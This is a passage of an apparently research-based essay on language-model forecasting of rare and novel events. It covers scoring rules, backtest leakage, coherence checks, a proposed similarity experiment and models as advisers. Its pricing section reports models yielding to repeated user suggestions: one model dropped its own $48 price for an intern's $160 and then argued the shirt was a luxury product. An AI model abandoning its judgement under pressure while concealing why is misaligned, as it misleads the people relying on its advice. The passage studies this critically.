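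The events also have to be independent, and catastrophes often aren't. One war could cause a blackout, a market crash and a famine, so three correct warnings about them might reflect one good judgement, or one lucky guess. It would be hard, too, to find 300 rare events that resemble one another. A model could learn to give election outsiders a 0.1% chance of winning and still be wrong about the chance of a power grid failure.

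FutureEval's score penalizes errors about rare events more than the Brier score does, but this also makes results depend heavily on luck. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance scores 0.9 points more than one who gives it 1% if the event doesn't happen, and 230 points less if it does. One surprise therefore cancels out the gains from about 250 questions where the event doesn't happen. In numeric questions, some of the worst errors are never scored, because Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's expected range.

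The Brier score's small penalties for errors about rare events also affect how forecasters rank. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and scores about 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but has some skill at predicting the others, and scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so a benchmark that ranks models by Brier score would select the second forecaster.

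Calibration can be misleading too. If 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues compare this with a forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is more useful but less well calibrated.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an older model, could predict conflict escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o never predicted an escalation, so it was right in 115 cases but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that wasn't given the countries' names predicted all five. Its published score implies about 17 false alarms, so it was less accurate overall, but a government would probably have found it more useful.

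### Leaked outcomes and copied prices

Researchers can collect a larger sample of rare events by *backtesting*, which means asking a model to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. But information about the outcome can leak into the test, and several of the leaks that Paleka and colleagues describe are especially serious for novel events.

Using only questions that have already resolved can reveal their answers. If a researcher in 2028 selects questions this way, one about whether a blackout will happen before the end of 2030 can be included only if the blackout has already happened, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had resolved early like this. Questions about unprecedented events are particularly prone to this problem because they often have distant deadlines.

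Search engines can reveal later events even when they return only old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A model using that search in a backtest could appear to have predicted a danger that few people were discussing at the time. The effect is probably strongest for events that changed what people search for, which are often unprecedented.

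Live tournaments avoid these leaks because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench's market questions come with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with those prices and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market.

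Dominus also compared the institute's own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools of the leading systems, so a current system can do better than 51.5 without the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a little-known group, Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion over 25 rounds and finds that superforecasters added far more in the one round available.

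If a model relies on the market price, its score mostly measures the traders' reasoning. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the model copied it, because two good forecasters will often agree. An event like the nationwide blackout may have no market, or one with too few traders to be informative, so the model would have to estimate the probability without a useful price.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that current models can forecast well without copying, at least on ordinary questions. They blocked known prediction-market sites, withheld pages containing later information, and used questions from after the models' training. The leading models still matched the market on 54 questions linked to Polymarket, and three scored slightly above it. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain by copying. The study doesn't show how the same models would perform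 without relevant news or close precedents.

### A tournament result that would decide

To settle the disagreement about good scores, a tournament would need questions where resemblance and causes lead to different forecasts. Before each question opened, non-participants could pick the past case that looks most like the event and the one with the most similar causes. For most questions, both cases would support the same forecast. The important questions are those where they would not, for example because the similar-looking case ended in failure and the causally similar one did not.

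If the bots matched the professionals on ordinary questions but did much worse than them on the novel ones, that would be strong evidence for the surface-similarity hypothesis. If they matched the professionals on both, that would count against the idea that surface similarity misleads bots more than people. The comparison with professionals is necessary because novel questions are harder for everyone. But professionals may also follow the wrong precedent, as Gilovich's sportswriters and coaches did, so the organisers should check whether the bots' errors tend towards the answer suggested by the similar-looking case.

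The spring confidence interval implies that the score varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, a tournament would need roughly 200 questions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, FutureEval would take nearly seven years to collect 200 questions of the important type if they made up one in ten. The organisers could speed this up by writing such questions on purpose.

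Simulations like those of Ashok and colleagues would be faster, because the researcher decides what causes what. The researcher could give a new event the names and setting of one past event and the causes of another, then check which of the two the model's forecast followed.

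## How the effect could be measured

A tournament that could settle the question would take years, but researchers can already run some tests that compare a model's answers with one another. These tests don't need outcomes, so they can include questions about 2030 or 2100.

### Betting against a forecaster

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the *guaranteed profit*, which is the most that a bettor could be sure of winning, per dollar of total stakes, by buying or selling bets on each event at the model's stated probabilities. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

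In their worked example, a model estimated three probabilities for a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations:

| The return will be | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third of a dollar |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third of a dollar |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third of a dollar |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167, but add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays about 0.261 for the first two bets and receives about 0.272 for the third. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor wins a third of a dollar on one bet and owes a third on another. If it falls elsewhere, no bet pays anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011. This is also the forecasts' distance from coherence, because changing each of the three by 0.011 would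 make them add up, and no smaller change would.

Andrews and Sarkar put 14 such questions to 15 models for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score, probably because nobody can predict daily returns very well.

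The measure also works for the distant future. When gpt-oss-120b estimated the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, nearly four times the figure for the next day. The questions about distant days were also more complicated, since the model had to assume that the stock would still be listed.

### What the stray remarks did

Andrews and Sarkar added seven irrelevant notes to their prompts, and they list all but one, a remark about loving to gamble, as significantly increasing incoherence. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from the note about a gut feeling of 70% and from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this".

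A very small pull towards the 70% in the note could produce a tenfold increase in the guaranteed profit. Suppose the model gives that 70% a weight of 4.5% in every answer. The probabilities of the four ranges that the return could fall in should add up to 100%, but they now add up to about 108% because each one moves slightly towards 70%. Selling a quarter of a dollar on each range then gives a guaranteed profit of 0.02, ten times the usual 0.002. The effect on a single forecast would be easy to miss for an event with a probability of 60%, but the same weight would raise an estimate of 1% for the blackout to about 4%.

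This calculation can't explain all the results, because the remarks about coffee and optimism contain no number. Perhaps the optimistic note made the model rate any event as more likely, whether it was a gain or a loss. Andrews and Sarkar did not report which way the forecasts moved, so this is a guess.

A shift in the forecasts can also leave the guaranteed profit unchanged. If the optimistic note had raised every estimate of a gain and lowered every estimate of a loss by matching amounts, the forecasts would have stayed coherent. The measure therefore gives only a minimum size for the shift. If the guaranteed profit rises by 0.018, at least one forecast must have moved by 1.8 percentage points, but they may all have moved much further.

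A rise in incoherence does not prove that the added text was irrelevant, because naming the company and adding a real headline about it also made the forecasts less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, so researchers have to ask each question in a separate conversation to see what forecasts ordinary users get.

### Checking related questions

Stock returns make it easy to write questions with known logical relations, but researchers can also check answers to ordinary forecasting questions for consistency. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already done this with ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The *negation* rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, and the *paraphrase* rule requires two wordings of the same question to get the same answer. Under another rule, for conditional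 probabilities, the probability that China invades Taiwan, multiplied by the probability of a blackout if it does, must equal the probability of both.

They also use a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If a model answers *p* to one wording and *q* to another, the profit is:

> profit = −2 × ln(√(*p* × *q*) + √((1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)))

A pair of answers fails if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the profit from answering 50% to one wording and 40% to the other. Answering 1% and 4% gives almost exactly the same profit, but under Andrews and Sarkar's measure the 50% and 40% pair would count as more than three times worse (0.05 against 0.015). The logarithmic version is therefore better for rare events.

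OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites. The paraphrase failures may not all reflect sensitivity to wording, because o1-mini might also have failed many of these checks if it had received the identical question twice.

Some of the rules are better indicators of accuracy than others. Across the models tested, failures of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or satisfy other rules better.

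Later work has confirmed that coherence and accuracy do not always improve together. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies the same checks to a small model before and after training it to forecast. The training reduced paraphrase violations by a third but increased negation violations by 46%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. Correcting the forecasts with a language model that had no special training removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model that Yuan and colleagues trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts removed 82% to 90% of the violations and improved the Brier score by 9%.

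The best current models can be much more coherent when the prompt contains all the information they need. Yang's and other forecasting tasks leave more to judgement, but in *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past mistakes. The models estimated directly the probability that a claim was true. They also estimated the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if it was or wasn't, which Potash combined into a second answer. The direct and combined answers differed by an average of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The difference was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. In all seven models, larger differences went with less accurate answers, so a large difference is a useful warning of inaccuracy even when the correct answer is unknown.

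### Coherent but misled

Passing all these checks would not show what an estimate is based on. The forecaster who gave the island electricity company 80% of the weight because it resembled the company with four regional grids gives an 80% chance that all four grids will fail and a 20% chance that they won't. These add up to 100%, even though the 80% is four times what the structural weights would give. Any forecaster who keeps the same weights from question to question will satisfy all the laws of probability, because shares of a fixed total always add up correctly, so a bettor would find no inconsistency to exploit.

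Coherence tests can detect the influence of surface similarity only when the resemblance differs between prompts, for example when one conversation mentions a squirrel and another does not. Even then, someone has to decide that the squirrel is irrelevant before calling the two probability estimates incoherent.

### A two-by-two test

A more direct test would vary the two kinds of similarity separately. Nobody seems to have published such a test for forecasts, so the following is a proposal.

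Hackers have broken into the company that runs four regional grids from separate control rooms, and a model has to estimate the probability that they will black out all four. Each prompt describes one earlier break-in, and in every case the hackers brought down the whole system. Suppose the average answers are (all figures invented):

| Past case | Surface match | Structural match | Estimate | Log-odds |
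|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company with separately run grids | Yes | Yes | 12% | −1.99 |
| Electricity company with one control room | Yes | No | 10% | −2.20 |
| Railway with separately run regions | No | Yes | 5% | −2.94 |
| Railway with one control room | No | No | 4% | −3.18 |

Each effect is the average log-odds with a match minus the average without one:

> surface effect = −2.09 − (−3.06) = 0.97
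>
> structural effect = −2.47 − (−2.69) = 0.22

The surface match multiplies the odds by about 2.6, while the structural match multiplies them by only 1.25. A forecaster who reasoned from causes would show the opposite pattern, because the failure of a system with separately run parts shows that an attack can spread from one part to another, as the hackers' attack would have to do here. Whether the victim ran trains or power lines should matter much less.

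The weighted average can also convert these figures into weights. If the model would have answered 3% with no past case in the prompt, the two railways received about 1% and 2% of the weight, and the two electricity companies about 7% and 9%.

The outcome must be the same in all four cases, because a case in which the system failed is different evidence from one in which it survived. The test is also worth repeating with four cases in which the system survived, which should lower the estimate. If the cases about electricity companies still raised it, the model would be reacting to the topic (priming) rather than using the case as a precedent.

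Each prompt should contain only one case. Puranam and colleagues cite research showing that people get better at noticing structural similarity when they compare several analogies. A model shown all four cases together might identify how they differ and then perform better than it would for an ordinary user.

The test also can't show which cases a model would recall by itself, because it only measures how much weight the model gives to a case in the prompt. To study recall, researchers could leave out the past cases and describe the company as an electricity company in some prompts and as a railway in others, keeping the layout and the kind of attack the same.

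### How close published studies come

Varying only one kind of similarity isn't enough, because statements about the same mechanism tend to share words, so a model that only matched words could seem to understand causes. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) asks models whether one statement explains another, and finds that they are more likely to say yes when the statements share more vocabulary, whether or not the explanation is genuine. Larger models accepted more of the true explanations, but also more of the false ones with similar wording.

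*From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a made-up language to test whether a model applies a rule or copies the closest example. Each prompt shows examples of how endings attach to invented words, then asks for a new combination. The two methods give different answers, so researchers can tell from the answer which one the model used. A forecast is harder to interpret because either method could produce 10%, so researchers have to compare forecasts across prompts to tell the methods apart.

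The availability test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* has a model estimate how likely an outcome is, with or without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. The test doesn't vary how closely the example resembles the question, and a recent example can be real evidence about how likely the outcome is. The test uses an 11-point percentage scale, on which 1% and 4% would probably both be recorded as 0%.

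*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) is the closest study to the surface half of the proposed test. Four AI agents analysed 843 invented records and estimated the probability that an attacker would win decisively in a conflict in 2028. The records were the same each time, but Yang described the conflict as China against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus, or "state A" against "island polity B". The agents generally gave Turkey a higher probability of a decisive win than China, and most had already done so before seeing any data.

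The names had an even larger effect in a medical task. Given the same patient records, the agent GLM-5.2 always concluded that an exposure caused throat cancer when Yang called it alcohol, but only 12% of the time when Yang called it a Covid vaccine. Telling the agent exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure raised the vaccine figure to 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions did not depend on the names in either the medical or the geopolitical task, so models don't necessarily show large effects of this kind.

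These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, since alcohol does cause throat cancer and an analyst who knows that should need less evidence to believe it. The two-by-two test needs invented companies because real names convey information that could justify a different estimate. Yang's medical task also shows the value of reversing the outcome. In one version, a flawed method of analysis hid a real harm, and in another it showed a harm that did not exist. Three of the four agents were more likely to end their analysis with the flawed method when its result matched their prior beliefs.

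### Ruling out the other explanations

As with the squirrel, a surface effect of 0.97 could be due to a bias towards what resembles the question, reasonable use of a cue, compliance or random variation. The test needs controls for the last three.

*Repeated runs* reduce the error from random variation. If a model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, running each of the four prompts 25 times gives both effects a standard error of 0.1. The surface effect in the example would then be nearly ten standard errors from zero, but the structural effect would be just over two.

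Repeating one prompt doesn't show whether the result depends on its wording, so researchers should also use *several wordings per item*. Potash's method for separating the two kinds of inconsistency would work here. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and, for each question, averaged the gaps between the direct and combined answers. The average of three noisy gaps is unlikely to be exactly zero even if the true gap is, so Potash corrected for this:

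> persistent gap² = average of (mean gap)² − (variance between wordings) ÷ 3

The correction can make a large difference. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. After the correction, Gemini's gap was 0.28, while GLM's was 0.11 and not reliably different from zero. Averaging repeated answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave Gemini's in place.

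Researchers also have to obtain the probabilities the same way throughout. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured one open model's violation of the negation rule as 0.293 from token probabilities and 0.122 from stated ones.

*Placebo text* helps to rule out the possibility that the model is going along with a user who seems worried about attacks. The placebo could be a neutral description of how electricity companies protect their control rooms, which covers the same topic without describing a precedent. Neutral articles alone raised small models' forecasts by 3 to 7 points, so researchers should subtract the placebo's effect before attributing the rest to the past case. The placebo should be about as long as the case, and a second one should be about railways.

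*Labelled and unlabelled versions*, which name the test in some prompts but not in others, can show whether a model is complying with the experimenter. The material should also be new, because a familiar task can make a model look far more conformist. In another of Bose's results, when the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group's wrong answer 46% of the time on the textbook task and 4% on an invented one.

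Prompts could also vary how the case was said to be chosen, to test whether the model treats a user's mention of a case as evidence that it is relevant. Some prompts could state that a computer picked the case at random from a list of break-ins, and others that an engineer chose it. If the surface effect appeared only when an engineer chose the case, the model would be relying on the engineer's judgement of relevance, which is sensible. An equally large effect with random selection could not be defended in this way.

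*Human raters* are also needed to rule out reasonable use of a cue. Two electricity companies may run the same control software, which would make the supposed surface match partly structural. Engineers who don't know the purpose of the test could rate how much each case should change the estimate and explain why. Researchers would then drop the cases where the engineers thought the shared industry mattered, or rewrite them, for example by stating that the two companies used unrelated equipment. Resemblance could mislead the engineers too, so their explanations are more useful than their ratings.

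The remaining control is *graded novelty*. The two-by-two test should include familiar events, new combinations of familiar parts, and events of a new kind. If models rely on resemblance because they lack anything better, the surface effect should grow as precedents become scarcer. That would make the reliance understandable, but it would be justified only if the resemblance were informative, which the raters judge.

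The surface effect would seem to grow with novelty even if the model always gave the past case the same weight, because novel events usually get lower probabilities and a given weight raises a low estimate much further in log-odds. Researchers should therefore compare events that differ in novelty but have similar probabilities, such as a novel event and a flood that happens about once a century.

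Experiments also need many scenarios, because the details of any one story could affect the result. If the true surface effect varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.6, 40 scenarios would give a standard error of about 0.1, however many times each was run. Forty scenarios, each with four prompts in three wordings run 25 times, would produce 12,000 answers before adding any controls, far fewer than the 365,100 that Andrews and Sarkar collected.

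### Tests on past surprises

The two-by-two test can show what moves an estimate, but not whether the estimate is accurate. Checking accuracy requires known outcomes, and the quickest way to get them is to backtest on events that were once unprecedented. But it is hard to find a model whose training data doesn't include those events.

Telling a current model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work well. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the term did not exist when the calls took place. Instructing the model not to use later information did not eliminate the problem. Hiding the companies' names is also unreliable, because a model could identify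 70% of the companies from parts of the calls with the names removed.

Leaks can be harder to spot when the model doesn't mention the later event. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training with questions that resolved later. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the first group. Harder questions in the second group could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that were new to both. Checking the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the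 leaks, because almost none of it referred to later events.

The alternative is to use a model that has never seen the later text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several smaller models of this kind from other developers, including ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could ask the 2019 version of ChronoGPT about a pandemic that closes most of the world's schools, or ask talkie about a weapon that destroys a city with a single bomb.

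Even these models contain some information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because its training text included later introductions and wrongly dated documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 dated events. The check is informative only if a model can recall events from before its cutoff, because a model that recalls no events will also appear free of leaks.

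Talkie's weakness is a separate problem. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives the conversational version of talkie 22.6 on knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.2. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie rated a second world war unlikely. This could reflect a bias in how it uses precedents, but it could just as well reflect limited ability or the opinions of people writing in the 1920s. A result from talkie would be weak evidence about a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2.

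Levine and colleagues have so far measured surprise instead of probability. They used talkie to compute how unlikely the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events was. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But a description can be surprising because of its vocabulary, so this measure mixes the novelty of the event with the novelty of the words. Talkie's training cutoff may also not be the only cause of the rise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) uses a similar measure on Chinese history and finds that surprise at events after 1840 also rises in models of older text without such a cutoff.

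The choice of questions creates a further bias. If researchers ask only about surprises that happened, a model that gives 30% to every imaginable catastrophe will appear to forecast well. They would also have to ask about events that seemed just as possible in 1930 but never happened, such as a war between Britain and the United States. They would need to choose these events from documents of the time, without using hindsight. Scoring forecasts of rare events takes hundreds of questions, so a handful of famous surprises would not be enough.

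A correct forecast also wouldn't show how the model arrived at it. A model trained on text up to 1930 might have predicted a second world war because that text contained so much about the first, or because it inferred the effects of debt and rearmament. Researchers could investigate this by running the two-by-two test on such a model, using cases from before 1931 and questions whose outcomes are now known. This would show which kind of similarity changed the model's estimates and whether the changes made them more accurate.

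## Using models as advisers on novel high-stakes decisions

An error in an estimate does practical harm only when it changes what someone does. Suppose a hospital group can spend $1 million on extra fuel storage for its generators, which would prevent a $100 million loss if a cyberattack blacked out the continental United States (invented figures). If the blackout has probability *p*, the storage prevents an average loss of *p* × $100 million, so it is worth buying if this comes to more than $1 million. In general, for a precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*:

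> take the precaution if *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

The threshold here is 1%. If reading about a squirrel raises a model's estimate from 0.5% to 2%, the estimate now supports buying the storage. A rise from 20% to 30% is much larger in percentage points but doesn't change the decision, because both figures are above the threshold. An irrelevant past case can also easily push a low estimate over a low threshold, since it needs only about 1.5% of the weight to raise the estimate from 0.5% to 2%.

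The cost of a wrong decision depends on how far the correct probability is from the threshold. If the correct probability is 0.5%, buying the storage wastes $500,000 on average. If it is 5% and the model's estimate is 0.5%, not buying the storage costs $4 million on average.

### Advice in crises and in medicine

Most studies of models as advisers record the models' recommendations but not the probabilities behind them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76 scenarios about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. The options ran from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models answered each prompt five times with the options shuffled, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something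 milder in others, which a user who asked only once would not see.

Some prompts added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points in DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points in two others, with no significant change in the remaining five. But a threat to survival is a reason to consider stronger measures, so the added text may have been relevant to the decision.

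The name of the state mattered more. In otherwise identical scenarios, 31% of responses across the eight models were nuclear when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. The difference could be a reaction to the name, but states also have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the explanations examined for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the difference a bias.

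The language of a prompt is harder to defend as a relevant factor. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries in which only that language varies. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

In medicine, researchers can compare the advice with what doctors consider right. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's consumer health service how urgently 60 invented patients needed care. In half of the prompts, family or friends played down the symptoms. Where doctors could reasonably choose between two levels of urgency, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. They had no significant effect in clear cases. This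 is the pattern to expect from a decision threshold, because a small influence can change the advice only when the judgement is already close to the threshold.

Nearly all of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, and only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care. If the service had simply believed the relatives, we would expect most of the changes to be in that direction.

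Other medical studies vary who is speaking. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) rewrites 1,000 exam cases in either a clinician's or a patient's voice, keeping the clinical facts the same. Every model was less accurate on the patient versions, and the drop was no smaller in larger models. In *ROUNDS* (2026), models are given all the evidence and then a wrong diagnosis from either a clinician or a layperson. On one set of skin cases, average accuracy was 34% when the wrong diagnosis came from a clinician and 61% when it came from a layperson. Trusting a clinician more is reasonable, but the models already had the evidence they needed to reject the diagnosis.

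### A suggested price

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, tested business advice by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a price for a premium T-shirt, given its costs, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude Haiku and $58 from GPT Mini. Other runs added one sentence attributing a suggested price to an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey or some other source.

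In a separate experiment, the model first made its own recommendation. The user then asked "Are you sure?" and gave the suggested price and its source, repeating the suggestion up to four more times if the model didn't adopt it. The results, averaged over all sources, were:

| Suggested price | Average shift when suggested at the start, Claude Haiku | Same, GPT Mini | Adopted after up to five challenges, Claude Haiku | Same, GPT Mini |
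|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below the model's usual price | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 100% | 69% |
| 20% above | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 100% | 68% |
| 55% above | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 99% | 11% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 83% | 0% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows give an anchoring index of 0.45 for Claude Haiku and 0.69 for GPT Mini (calculated from averages because the medians are not available). Some of this anchoring is sensible, since a colleague's suggestion can be evidence. Claude Haiku generally moved further for McKinsey than for an intern, and both models gave little weight to $1,000.

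The model's responses to follow-up challenges are more worrying. The brief said luxury T-shirts sell for $100 to $180 and placed this shirt in a cheaper category, yet Claude Haiku usually ended up recommending $160. In one conversation it recommended $48, was told that an intern had suggested $160, and switched to $160, now arguing that the shirt was a luxury product. A manager who read only the final answer would not know that it came from the intern's suggestion.

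Repeating a suggestion adds no evidence, so most of this movement looks like compliance. But the timing and the challenging tone changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used only one product and two small models. The task most resembles judging an unprecedented event in that many answers are defensible, so a model can easily find reasons for whichever one the user suggests. Giving the models less financial information did not make them more resistant to suggestion.

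### How far people follow a model's estimate

A shifted estimate affects a decision only if the user gives it some weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 participants in a university course to forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant. They then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecast. Participants gave recommendations attributed to an AI system a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the system, compared with 0.55 for those attributed to a human expert. Another way of calculating the weight gave about 0.4 for all three sources. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so the comparison concerns only the labels.

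Suppose the hospital manager's own estimate would have been 0.5%, and a model's estimate is 2%. The manager's final estimate will exceed the 1% threshold if the weight on the model's estimate is above one third, as all of these weights are. This assumes that people weigh advice about small probabilities as they weigh advice about numbers of grant applications, but nobody in the experiment had to estimate a small probability.

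People often have trouble telling a model's good advice from its bad advice. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from an early GPT model on multiple-choice questions, and its correctness did not significantly affect how much weight they gave it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that feedback helps, but even with feedback, an unhelpful model persuaded people who were unsure of their answers 61% of the time. The figure fell to 21%, about the level of chance, only among people who were already very confident and received feedback. A manager thinking about a nationwide blackout is unlikely to be very confident and will get feedback too late to use it.

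Experienced forecasters may be less easily influenced by models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards language models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from forecasters getting closer to the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

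### Does this disqualify models?

The case against using models for such decisions is fairly strong. Estimates of rare events are often so close to the threshold for action that a stray remark can move them across it. The written justification may not mention that remark, and users give the result considerable weight. Cohen and Hage-Youssef add that a human adviser's weakness affects only the people who consult that adviser, while a model can repeat a mistake in millions of conversations. A thousand hospital groups that consulted the same model after the same alarming news story might all make the same mistake.

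Human advisers can also be swayed by irrelevant material. Irrelevant comparisons influenced Gilovich's coaches and sportswriters, and the American public's estimates of extinction risk changed by a factor of 750,000 with the format of the question. If this weakness were enough to disqualify models, it would disqualify almost all human advisers too, and models roughly match professional forecasters on near-term questions. The problem of scale remains, however, because a thousand hospital groups relying on the same model could all make the same mistake, while groups with different advisers would at least make different ones.

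Users can test a model on the exact question they care about. Kauk's 3,330 calls cost about $35. For a few dollars, the hospital group could ask about the blackout in fifty wordings, with and without the squirrel, and see whether the answers fall on different sides of 1%. Users can't run this test on a human expert, who would remember the earlier questions.

The user can also ask for scenarios and precedents without a final number, which makes the advice easier to check. An engineer can check a claim that one software supplier serves all three American grids, but not a 2% estimate given alone. Somebody still has to do the checking, because the model may choose precedents by surface similarity, as GPT-4 seems to have done with its business analogies, and its prose can mislead. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose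 from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis, but some changed their minds because the analysis stressed one striking detail or made a bad outcome more vivid.

These replies are good enough to reject a general ban, but they don't justify relying on a single answer when the estimate is near the threshold. The case for using models for such decisions depends on whether the available remedies work.

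### Prompts that ask for base rates or warn of bias

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compares 37 added instructions with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 ForecastBench questions. Average Brier scores were around 0.21, and some of the changes were:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Imagine 100 similar cases and count how many would happen | −0.014 |
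| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Avoid overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The harm from the Bayesian instruction was the only statistically significant change in the table in the main analysis. The top two changes were significant only in a simpler analysis. In a second study with longer prompts and two reasoning models, no prompt was reliably better than the plain request, and one written by superforecasters was worse.

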